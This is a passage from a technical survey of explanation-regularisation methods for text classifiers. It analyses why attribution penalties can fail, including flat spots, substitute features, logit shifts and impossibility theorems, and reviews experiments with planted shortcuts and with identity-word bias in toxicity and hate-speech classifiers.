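Here the name raises the logit by 4 if the review contains "terrible" and lowers it by 4 otherwise. At $(1,1)$, integrated gradients averages the slope $8\alpha - 4$ over the path and gives zero. The plain gradient correctly gives 4. Replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $g(x_1)$ and $g(x_2)$ makes both methods fail.

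| Logit, for a review with both words | Gradient for "Smith" | Integrated gradients for "Smith" | Effect of deleting "Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4g(x_2)$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| $8x_1x_2 - 4x_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $8g(x_1)g(x_2) - 4g(x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Varied training data make such a cancellation harder, and the risk is greatest when the shortcut always appears alongside similar words. For example, in a review that names Smith without calling anything terrible, integrated gradients gives the name a score of −4 under either of the last two functions, so a penalty on that review would have an effect.

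Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness, the rule that scores must add up to the change in output, overly restrictive. It keeps only linearity from the usual axioms and builds its scores from very simple functions whose explanation is clear.

### Substitutes

Suppose every review that names the director gives his full name, John Smith, and no other John appears. The logit contains $a\,x_{\text{John}} + b\,x_{\text{Smith}}$. The two inputs are always equal, so only the sum $a + b$ affects the predictions. If $a = 0$ and $b = 4$ before the penalty on "Smith", training can move to $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ without changing any prediction on the training data.

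The new score is perfectly faithful, and replacing "Smith" with "Jones" no longer changes the classifier's output. But the classifier still marks down this director's films, because it now relies on his first name. The explanation loss has removed the reliance on his surname but not the shortcut of judging a film by its director.

Ross saw a network switch in this way on small artificial images, which it could classify by checking either whether the four corner pixels had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule, and penalising the gradients at the corners made the network use the top row. When Ross penalised both places, accuracy fell to chance because there was no third rule to use. Real text usually offers more alternatives. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*,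 concede that suppressing some shortcuts can make a model rely more on others, and argue that the remedy is to identify all of them beforehand.

Substitutes also make it hard to tell what the penalty did. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the features can both reflect the individual model and stay the same when the model is retrained. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If "John" and "Smith" are interchangeable, a drop in the score for "Smith" may come only from a new random seed, so a fair comparison needs several training runs with the penalty and several without.

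Redundant features can hide a model's reliance on a feature without changing that reliance. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical bank whose loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the classifier's sum without changing any decisions, because this term is zero for every applicant. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so gender's share of the total absolute weight has dropped from 90% to 0.06%. An explanation loss on normalised scores would be low for this classifier. A penalty on the gender weight itself would stay high, unless the data also contained a substitute for gender.

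Their general theorem concerns data that lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional input space. The outputs on the data fix the classifier's slopes along the surface but not its slopes in directions that leave the surface. So for any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another with the same outputs on all the data and with gradients that match almost any chosen target, with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. The same holds for Input×Gradient.

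Text is an extreme case because texts up to a given length are isolated points in embedding space, and a function's outputs at those points don't determine its gradients there. A smooth function can therefore agree with the original classifier on every possible text, including every text with "Smith" deleted or replaced, and still have a gradient of zero for "Smith" wherever the name occurs.

Gradient descent need not find such a function, but Anders and colleagues found manipulated image classifiers by training for them. Their loss was the difference from the old classifier's outputs plus a weighted mismatch between the explanations and a target. Explanation regularisation uses a loss of the same form, with labels in place of the old outputs. The two procedures differ more in purpose than in mathematics. The distinction between them depends on whether the data penalise the reliance that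 the explanations are supposed to rule out, and the training data do not penalise a shortcut that works on every example.

### Logit shifts

A classifier turns its logits $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If we add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit, the top and bottom of this fraction both gain a factor $e^{h(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, so the task loss and accuracy do too. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $h$, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

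Let the logit for "negative" be $4x_2$ and the logit for "positive" be 0. Subtracting $4x_2$ from both gives 0 for "negative" and $-4x_2$ for "positive". Any score computed from the "negative" logit is now zero for "Smith", even though deleting the name still lowers the probability of "negative" from 98% to 50%. This applies to integrated gradients and even to occlusion, which measures the effect of deletion directly, but on the logit rather than the probability.

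Ordinary training can end up here by accident. Suppose the two logits are $b_{\text{neg}}x_2$ and $b_{\text{pos}}x_2$, and we penalise the logit of the correct label. On a negative review, the task loss pushes $b_{\text{neg}}$ up and $b_{\text{pos}}$ down by equal amounts. The penalty holds $b_{\text{neg}}$ near zero, but $b_{\text{pos}}$ can keep falling.

Only positive reviews that name Smith penalise $b_{\text{pos}}$, and there are few of these when the shortcut is strong. Suppose 95 of the 100 reviews that name him are negative, and let $D = b_{\text{neg}} - b_{\text{pos}}$ be the name's real effect. The total penalty is $95\,b_{\text{neg}}^2 + 5\,b_{\text{pos}}^2$. For a given $D$, the best split between the two weights reduces this to $4.75D^2$. Penalising the difference itself on all 100 reviews would give $100D^2$, about twenty times as much.

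*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a large image classifier. A change to the classifier that left its probabilities the same made heatmaps computed from the logits highlight the upper left corner, whatever the picture showed. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

We can easily close this gap by computing the explanation loss from the difference between two logits or from the log-probabilities, as the penalty of Ross and colleagues does. The gap doesn't affect the two-word worked example, which has one logit and, in effect, a second fixed at zero. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend judging deletion tests by changes in probability or accuracy because of the same gap.

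### Mixing between layers

Attention weights can also miss a word's effect on the output. Suppose the first layer copies a number from the position of "Smith" to the position of "terrible", and the number is 1 if the name is present and 0 if it is not. In the last layer, the summary token puts all its attention on "terrible", and the classifier multiplies the copied number by 4. Its attention on "Smith" is zero, as the annotator wanted, but deleting the name still lowers the logit by 4.

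A penalty on last-layer attention does not affect that copying. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection about older recurrent networks with attention, where a word can also influence the output through the network's memory.

Attention rollout and gradients both follow the copying in this example, but rollout ignores the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. A weight of 0.02 on a vector with an entry of 200 contributes 4, the same as a weight of 1 on an entry of 4. Training can lower the weight and enlarge the vector to compensate, and rollout would reflect only the lower weight.

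### A limit on complete and linear methods

Integrated gradients gets past the flat spot and follows influence through all the layers, so one might hope that a more refined method of the same kind would close the remaining gaps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can't work in general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

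- It is complete, so the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley averages described earlier.

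The theorem is about someone who sees only the scores and has to decide how a small change in one feature affects the output, for example whether the output changes or stays constant. Their success is measured by how often they recognise a changing output and how often they recognise a constant one, each in the worst case over all models that fit the description. According to the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which the person could also achieve by tossing a coin without looking at the model.

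The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range being asked about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second assumption.

The idea of the proof can be shown in one dimension, with the empty baseline at 0 on a line, "Smith" at 1 and "Jones" at 1.2. Model A has a logit of 0 everywhere. Model B has a logit of $10(t-1)$ from $t = 0.8$ upwards, and below 0.8 it returns in a straight line to 0 at $t = 0$. Both models output 0 at "Smith" and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method must give "Smith" a score of 0 in both. Yet replacing "Smith" with "Jones" does nothing in model A and raises the logit by 2 in model B. The full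 proof likewise preserves the behaviour near the input and changes the function further away until the score reaches any desired value.

For explanation regularisation, the result means that a zero score from integrated gradients is compatible with either behaviour. However, in model B, moving "Smith" all the way to the baseline has no effect, and the score correctly reflects this. The theorem concerns changes near the input, whereas deleting a word is a large change. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes the plain gradient, which is not complete, always gives the right answer.

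Another limitation is that the theorem considers the worst case over all possible models, and training may never produce the worst ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. None of the data were text, and the tests used small changes in numerical features, so the results are only indirect evidence about swapping words.

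The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. According to its calculations, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's slopes are bounded. Testing sensitivity to a director's name takes far fewer runs, since someone can try a hundred other names in a hundred runs.

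*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead traces the failures to models not being trained to produce valid attributions, and proposes training them to do so. An ordinary explanation loss doesn't do this, because it doesn't reward scores for matching the effect of deleting a word.

### What a gradient bound can prove

A penalty on gradients can guarantee something about behaviour if it covers the whole path between two inputs. Let $e$ be the embeddings of a review that names Smith and $e'$ the embeddings of the same review with "Jones" instead. Let $f$ be the difference between the two logits, so that logit shifts cannot interfere. Moving in a straight line from $e'$ to $e$ and adding up the slopes gives the total change:

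$$f(e) - f(e') = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(e' + \alpha(e-e')\big)\cdot(e-e')\,d\alpha.$$

The two texts differ only at the name, in position $i$, so only that part of the gradient counts. If its length is at most $\delta$ everywhere on the path, then

$$|f(e) - f(e')| \le \delta\,\|e_i - e'_i\|.$$

The change in output is at most the steepest slope times the distance. For the flat-spot function $4g$, the slope reaches 6 halfway along, so the bound is 6, while the true change is 4. A penalty on real texts would cover only the slopes at the two ends, which are both zero.

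The integral is also the integrated-gradients score of "Smith" with the "Jones" text as the baseline. Because the two texts differ in only one word, completeness makes this score exactly equal to the effect of replacing that word. The score can therefore be computed without gradients, by running the model on both texts and subtracting one output from the other.

A zero slope at the input keeps the output nearly constant around it only if the slope can't change quickly. If the slope changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance, then over a distance $r$ the output changes by at most $\tfrac12 Hr^2$. This explains why Heo and colleagues needed strong smoothing, which lowers $H$. It also means that a penalty at single points can work when $r$ is small.

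For words, $r$ is not small. Embeddings are isolated points, so no word lies a tiny step away from "Smith". If two embeddings have length $\ell$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the distance between them is $\ell\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. For unrelated directions, with $c = 0$, the distance is about $1.4\ell$, and even with $c = 0.9$ it is about $0.45\ell$. Deleting a word can be an even bigger step, because it changes the position of every later word, and the model's input also encodes positions.

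Ghitu and colleagues, whose training method builds on bounding gradients over a region, publish a looser version of the bound, $\delta\epsilon(1+\tfrac12\epsilon)$ for changes of size up to $\epsilon$. Their proof wrongly assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives. A function with fine ripples can have a small slope everywhere but very large curvature. Their bound still holds, because integrating the gradient gives the tighter bound $\delta\epsilon$ without using second derivatives.

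Keeping the gradient small along the entire path is harder. For text, Ghitu and colleagues swap unwanted words for other words and penalise the largest gradients they find. Their method checks the gradient at real texts, which are the ends of the paths, but not at points in between, so the flat-spot function would pass this check.

Training on altered inputs avoids gradients, but random alterations can leave the model relying heavily on irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model in which $D$ irrelevant features each copy the answer exactly, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features, those features still hold a share $D/(D+K)$ of the total weight. With $D = 90$ and $K = 10$, that is 90%. The model can keep using the copies because the noise averages out across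 them. A single word embedding in BERT has 768 numbers, so the same averaging could happen within one word.

Interval arithmetic can bound the gradient at every point in a region. Instead of single numbers, the software passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer, forwards and then backwards. This takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. But the limits widen at every layer, and in a large network they become too wide to be useful. Heo and colleagues, who use the same technique to bound outputs, recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers. Ghitu and colleagues apply it to small image networks but not to BERT. Even where the bound holds, it covers only the words that someone named. If only "Smith" was named, a classifier that switched from "Smith" to "John" would still satisfy the bound.

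## Experiments with a planted shortcut

With real text, it is hard to say which words a classifier should ignore, or how accurate it would be if it ignored them. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut themselves, by adding a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. A classifier that relies on the cue makes mistakes on the test set, so researchers can detect this reliance from its test accuracy, without an attribution method.

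Suppose we insert "Smith" into every negative training review and "Jones" into every positive one. We then insert one of the two names at random into each test review. A classifier that uses only the name gets about half the test reviews right. One that ignores the names should do as well as a classifier trained on the original reviews, so a good experiment also reports the accuracy of a classifier trained that way.

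Average accuracy alone can't distinguish a classifier that follows the name from one that guesses, since both score 50%. Worst-group accuracy can. We divide the test set into groups, usually by label and cue, and take the lowest accuracy of any group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

The reviews fall into four groups by sentiment and name. A classifier that relies only on the name gets 100% on negative reviews with "Smith" and positive reviews with "Jones", but 0% on the other two groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Random guessing gets about 50% in every group. According to *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA made worst-group accuracy a standard measure.

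The measure is coarse when a group is small. *UNMASK* (2026) reports it for a sentence-pair task where the hardest of six groups has only 87 examples. Three methods had the same average, 77.01%, because each got an average of 67 of those 87 examples right.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues planted their shortcut in images of handwritten digits by putting a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In training, the shade of grey depended on the digit, and in testing it was random. Their network normally reached 96% test accuracy, but only 55% with the squares. A network using only the shade would have scored about 10%, so theirs was using both the shade and the shape of the digit. When they penalised the gradients inside the squares, test accuracy returned to the normal level.

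They found the same in a numerical dataset that combined flower and tumour measurements, either of which could predict the label. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After they trained the model with a penalty on those measurements, removing them made almost no difference.

Their text experiment used newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, with no planted cue and no marked words. They trained a series of classifiers, each with a penalty on the words that had the largest gradients in the earlier ones. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. Their evidence that the penalty removes a known shortcut therefore comes from image and tabular data.

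Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, planted words in film reviews, and penalised a different attribution score called contextual decomposition. This method splits the network's calculation into a part $\beta$ for some chosen words and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. At the input, $\beta$ holds the embeddings of the chosen words. A layer that only multiplies and adds can process the two parts separately, but other layers need a rule for dividing their output. For a unit that replaces negative values with zero, one such rule gives $\beta$ whatever the unit would output for $\beta$ alone, and gives $\gamma$ the remainder. At the end, the two parts add up to the logits:

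$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x).$$

The final $\beta$ is the score of the chosen words as a group, so it can include interactions among them. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between a target and this score after rescaling with a softmax.

The software computes $\beta$ during the forward pass, so training doesn't require differentiating a derivative. This mainly saves time when the early layers of a network are frozen. On the decoy digits, one pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with this penalty, 11.2 seconds with the gradient penalty and 4.7 seconds with neither.

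The film-review experiment used a recurrent network and three kinds of planted words. The table gives test accuracy when the planted words no longer indicate the label. For "she" and "he", the table covers only test sentences that contain one of them.

| Planted words (positive / negative) | Sentences affected | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video" | 100% | 56.6% ± 5.8 | 75.4% ± 0.9 |
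| "a" / "the" | 27% | 57.8% ± 0.8 | 68.2% ± 0.8 |
| "she" / "he" | 2% | 64.2% ± 3.1 | 78.0% ± 3.0 |

Accuracy rose by 10 to 19 points, which suggests that the network relied less on the planted words. But the comparison doesn't include a network trained on the original sentences, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy lost to the planted words was recovered with the penalty. It also doesn't include the gradient penalty.

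In later work on images, Friedrich and colleagues found that the contextual-decomposition penalty raised accuracy on decoy digits by 18.2 points when the masks marked the squares and by 17.8 points when the masks were arbitrary. The gradient penalty raised it by 19.9 and 3.3 points respectively. Some of the improvement on film reviews may therefore be unrelated to which words the penalty targeted. Penalising arbitrary words in the same reviews would test this.

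Contextual decomposition also needs its own rule for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this may make the method difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include most current language models.

### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

A gradient penalty works with any differentiable network but, as the flat spots in the theory section showed, the slope may be very different a short distance from the point it checks. Ghitu and colleagues call this the fragility of the gradient, and measure it by the smallest $\delta$ for which

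$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within a distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the function is linear throughout that neighbourhood, so its gradient is the same everywhere in it. If $\delta$ is large, a small gradient at $x$ is little evidence that the gradients around it are also small. Ghitu and colleagues computed upper limits on $\delta$ for the planted features in two sets of images. The plain gradient penalty lowered the average limit from 497 to 4.4 on decoy digits, but only from 6,742 to 5,763 on skin images with coloured squares.

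Their alternative, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient in the neighbourhood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R4}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for unwanted features and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The search therefore changes only the unwanted features, and the penalty applies only to their gradients.

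The R4 penalty penalizes the flat-spot function $w\,g(x_2)$, for which the plain penalty is zero at $x_2 = 1$. The function's slope at $x_2 = 0.9$ is $0.54w$, so with $\epsilon$ slightly above 0.1 the R4 penalty is at least $0.54\lambda|w|$, which pushes $w$ towards zero.

Finding the true maximum in a neural network takes too much computation, so there are three approximations:

- **Sampled:** the software tries $k$ random changes to the unwanted features and keeps the largest value. This takes $k$ forward and backward passes per example.
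- **Adversarial:** it searches for the worst change in $k$ steps, each in a direction that increases the value. This takes about twice as many passes, Ghitu and colleagues calculate.
- **Certified:** it computes an upper limit on the value with interval arithmetic. This takes two forward and backward passes, but doesn't scale to BERT.

The sampled and adversarial versions can miss the maximum, while the certified version overestimates it. The published formulas for all three also measure how much the gradient changes rather than how large it is. Taken literally, they would not penalise a straight-line function, however steep. The text versions penalise the gradient itself, so they don't have this problem.

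For text, the software swaps words instead of moving embeddings. It uses a list of unwanted words, which a method by Wang and Culotta extracts automatically by looking for words correlated with one label. The sampled version replaces some of the listed words in a review with random others from the list, repeats this several times, and takes the largest gradients. The adversarial version goes through the listed words in order, replacing each with the alternative from the list that gives the largest gradient. The penalty then applies to the altered review.

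### The Decoy IMDB experiment

Ghitu and colleagues tested this on Decoy IMDB, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position in each test review. The classifier was BERT with two added layers. The table gives means and standard deviations over several runs. "Smoothed" is a simpler variant that replaces random words throughout the review and averages the gradients.

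| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 50.0% ± 0.0 | 0.1% ± 0.0 |
| Plain gradient penalty | 71.4% ± 2.3 | 64.7% ± 19.7 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 74.0% ± 3.8 | 68.6% ± 25.3 |
| R4, sampled | 78.2% ± 3.6 | 74.0% ± 5.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 86.8% ± 2.7 | 83.0% ± 12.3 |

All four penalties greatly reduced the damage, and the adversarial version did best. Like the earlier film-review experiment, this one has no baseline classifier trained without the planted words, so it is unclear how close 86.8% comes to a full repair.

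The first row is hard to interpret because Ghitu and colleagues say only that the groups are predefined for each dataset. If the groups are the four combinations of label and planted word, a classifier that followed the word alone would score 50.0% and 0.1%. If the groups are just the two labels, a classifier that gave almost every review the same label would get the same scores. The classifier could do this because the planted word always comes first in training but can be anywhere in testing, so it may have learned to look for the word only at the start.

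There is also a reason why swapping words should help in this experiment in particular. The text versions penalise the gradient of the task loss, which has the weakness mentioned earlier: it shrinks as the classifier fits the data. For a positive review with logit $s$ and probability $p$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e}\log(1+e^{-s}) = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial e}.$$

Suppose "spielberg" adds 10 to the logit, "jonah" subtracts 10, and nothing else matters. On a positive training review, $1-p$ is about 0.00005, so the plain penalty almost vanishes no matter how steep the logit's slope is. If the software replaces "spielberg" with "jonah" and keeps the label, the classifier becomes confidently wrong and $1-p$ rises to 0.99995. For the same slope, the penalty is about 22,000 times larger.

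The improvement may come from the swapped reviews as much as from the gradients. A swapped review already contradicts the shortcut, so training on it with an ordinary task loss might also work. The Decoy IMDB comparison doesn't include this simpler method.

### How much the runs differ

The worst-group figures vary too much to establish how the methods rank. The adversarial version beats the plain penalty by 18 points, which is less than one standard deviation of the plain penalty's result. The averages over groups are stronger evidence for R4, because the difference there is 15 points and both standard deviations are below 3.

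The two columns are also inconsistent if the right-hand one averages each run's own worst group. In any run, the worst of up to four groups can be at most 75 points below the average over groups. With the smoothed penalty, the mean shortfall is 5.4 points, so the shortfall's standard deviation can be at most about 20. Adding the average's standard deviation of 3.8 points gives a maximum of about 24 for the worst group, but the table has 25.3.

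More likely, Ghitu and colleagues averaged each group's accuracy over the runs and then reported the lowest average. This can hide failures in individual runs. If one run gets 90% on positive reviews and 50% on negative ones, and another does the reverse, both groups average 70%, although the worst-group accuracy is 50% in each run. The worst-group accuracy of a typical run could therefore be well below the figures in the table, which matters to anyone who trains only one classifier.

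### Few masks, faulty masks and weight decay

Marking every training example takes a lot of work, so it matters how many need to be marked. On the small artificial images from the theory section, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. When they put marked examples in every training batch, 50 were enough. Friedrich and colleagues also found that a few dozen masks were enough for the gradient penalty to work on decoy digits.

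Ghitu and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their main test on decoy digits, the plain penalty quickly got worse as they removed masks, but they also reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. When they kept weight decay fixed, the number of masks made no difference to the plain penalty's accuracy, while changing the weight decay made a large difference. They suspect that in many earlier experiments, weight decay was the main thing that removed the shortcut, or was at least necessary for removing it. This fits with Heo and colleagues' finding that they needed strong weight decay to remove a flat spot.

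Weight decay can't explain every result, though. Ross and colleagues used the same small weight penalty with and without masks, and only the network with masks recovered. The certified version of R4 worked on decoy digits without weight decay, and failed only when it had no masks. These are the clearest cases in which the explanation loss itself changed the network's behaviour. The question is still open for text, because the tests that varied weight decay and masks used only images.

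With R4, masks that were too large did the most harm because they also suppressed features the network needed, while masks that were too small made little difference. Ghitu and colleagues found that with the plain penalty, accuracy fell at almost the same rate whatever the error in the masks, which they attribute to the penalty's dependence on weight decay. They advise improving the quality of masks before increasing their number.

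The number of masks matters less with a word list. A list that includes "dull" as well as "Smith" is the equivalent of an oversized mask.

### Shortcuts that are hard to mark

A planted word is an easy target because we know what it is and can mark it alone, but colour is harder. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and reversed the colours in testing. Every pixel of the digit carried both the shortcut and the shape, so no mask could separate them. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, the same as with ordinary training. Penalising the contextual-decomposition scores of single pixels raised it to 31.0%, which is above the 10% from guessing but still poor. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted several kinds of cue in images and found that attribution penalties raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

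Text has similar cues. If most negative reviews come from a website whose users write long, formal sentences, a classifier may learn to recognise that style, which no short list of words would capture.

Unnoticed shortcuts are a further problem, because removing only the known ones can make some predictions worse. Alavi (2026) analyses this in *Peel, Don't Whack* with a linear model that adds the weights of features pointing to the correct label and subtracts the weights of those pointing to the wrong one. Suppose a review's wording has a weight of 1, while the director's name and the studio's name each have a weight of 2. If the wording and the studio point to the right label but the director points to the wrong one, the total is $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, and the classifier is correct. If training removes only the studio's influence, the total becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, and the classifier is wrong.

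When both names are misleading, the total improves from $-3$ to $-1$. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more shortcuts, though accuracy in other groups may fall. The proof is about training on edited inputs, but the same arithmetic applies if an explanation loss reduces one weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged. An experiment with a single planted cue can't reveal this side effect.

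Planted words are also meaningless by design, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring them. This is rarely true of real words. In Alavi's model, ignoring a shortcut lowers accuracy on data from the same source if the proper evidence doesn't fully determine the label. A word can also be a shortcut in one text and proper evidence in another. In an online comment, for example, the name of a religion may identify the target of an insult or describe the writer, and penalizing every occurrence treats both uses the same.

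## Trials on real data: identity words in toxicity and hate-speech classifiers

The classifiers that websites use to find abusive comments can mistake a harmless comment for abuse because it names a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation. Liu and Avci's *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* gives the example of a classifier that rated "I am gay" 91.5% likely to be toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. Correcting this error is the best-known practical use of explanation regularisation.

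### How the bias arises

Suppose 10% of the training comments are toxic, but half of the comments that contain "gay" are. The word then raises the odds that a comment is toxic from 1:9 to 1:1, which adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the logit. Learning this association helps the classifier on comments from the same source, but it produces false positives (harmless comments flagged as toxic) on a site where people mostly use the word to describe themselves.

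The way researchers collect data strengthens the link. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) explains that hate speech is rare in ordinary text, so researchers search for it by keyword or take posts from sites where it is common. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly such keywords dominate the topics of three hate-speech datasets. All three scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.7 counts as high. In one of them, 88% of the tweets were hateful.

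### An integrated-gradients penalty on Wikipedia comments

Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network, which detects informative sequences of two to four words, on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10% of them toxic. They listed identity words, including "gay", "homosexual", "queer", "lesbian" and "teenage", and set the target score of each to zero, so the explanation loss was the squared integrated-gradients score of these words for the toxic class. Training lowered the average score of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.000.

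To test behaviour, they filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___" with different identity words. The correct label depends only on the template. They compared the false-positive rate for each word $t$ with the overall rate, and added up the gaps:

$$\sum_t \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|$$

They also tried a simpler remedy, replacing every identity word with the same placeholder. The table gives averages over five runs. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that the classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

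| Training | Sum of false-positive gaps, templates | AUC, templates | F1, real comments | F1, real comments with identity words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 2.77 | 0.885 | 0.728 | 0.692 |
| Placeholder | 0.00 | 0.930 | 0.607 | 0.528 |
| Penalty | 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.752 | 0.697 |

The placeholder makes every version of a template identical as input to the classifier, so the gaps are exactly zero. Zero gaps therefore show only that the words are interchangeable, and a classifier that flagged every template would also have them. The higher AUC is better evidence because it means the classifier also got better at telling toxic templates from harmless ones.

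The change was much smaller on real comments with identity words. False positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments, while missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. The comments came from the same source as the training data, where identity words are still useful clues to toxicity.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the placeholder reduces accuracy. The classifier that used it was 2.1 points less accurate on comments with identity words, but also 1.6 points less accurate on the whole test set. The placeholder doesn't change comments without identity words, so something else must have weakened that classifier as well.

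Liu and Avci also tried the reverse, setting a target score of 1 for a list of toxic words. This greatly raised accuracy when they used only 1% or 5% of the training data, and the benefit shrank as they added more. Both classifiers needed more data than this to outperform a rule that flags any comment containing a listed word.

### An occlusion penalty in BERT

Kennedy and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, training it on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. To make their list, they trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 words from those with the largest weights: "muslim", "muslims", "islam", "islamic", "allah", "jew", "jews", "jewish", "religion", "black", "blacks", "white", "whites", "brown", "africans", "mexican", "race", "woman", "women", "gay", "lesbian",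 "homosexual", "homosexuality", "transgender" and "democrat". For Stormfront, they kept the ten that were also strong predictors there: "jew", "jews", "jewish", "black", "blacks", "brown", "mexican", "muslim", "islam" and "homosexual".

The target score was again zero. One version of the penalty used plain occlusion. The other used sampling and occlusion (SOC), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the words near the identity word $w$, and the score is the average effect of masking $w$:

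$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{context}}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus w})\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_w \phi(w)^2$$

Here $s$ is the difference between the "hate" and "not hate" logits, so the logit shifts described earlier can't hide a word's effect. But opposite effects in different contexts can cancel out, as in the theory section, so a word can score zero and still affect the output. Kennedy and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets the classifier use the word together with its context.

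Their behavioural test used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the listed words, or 5,000 for the Stormfront list. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so they counted every flag as a false positive. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds.

| Training | Gab: false positives on news | Gab: F1 | Gab: recall | Stormfront: false positives on news | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: recall |
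|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 22.2 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 7.7 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
| Listed words deleted | 10.2 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Occlusion, $\alpha=0.1$ | 10.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 4.6 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| SOC, $\alpha=0.1$ | 16.8 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 6.1 | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| SOC, $\alpha=1$ | 9.9 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 4.6 | 55.0 | 54.4 |

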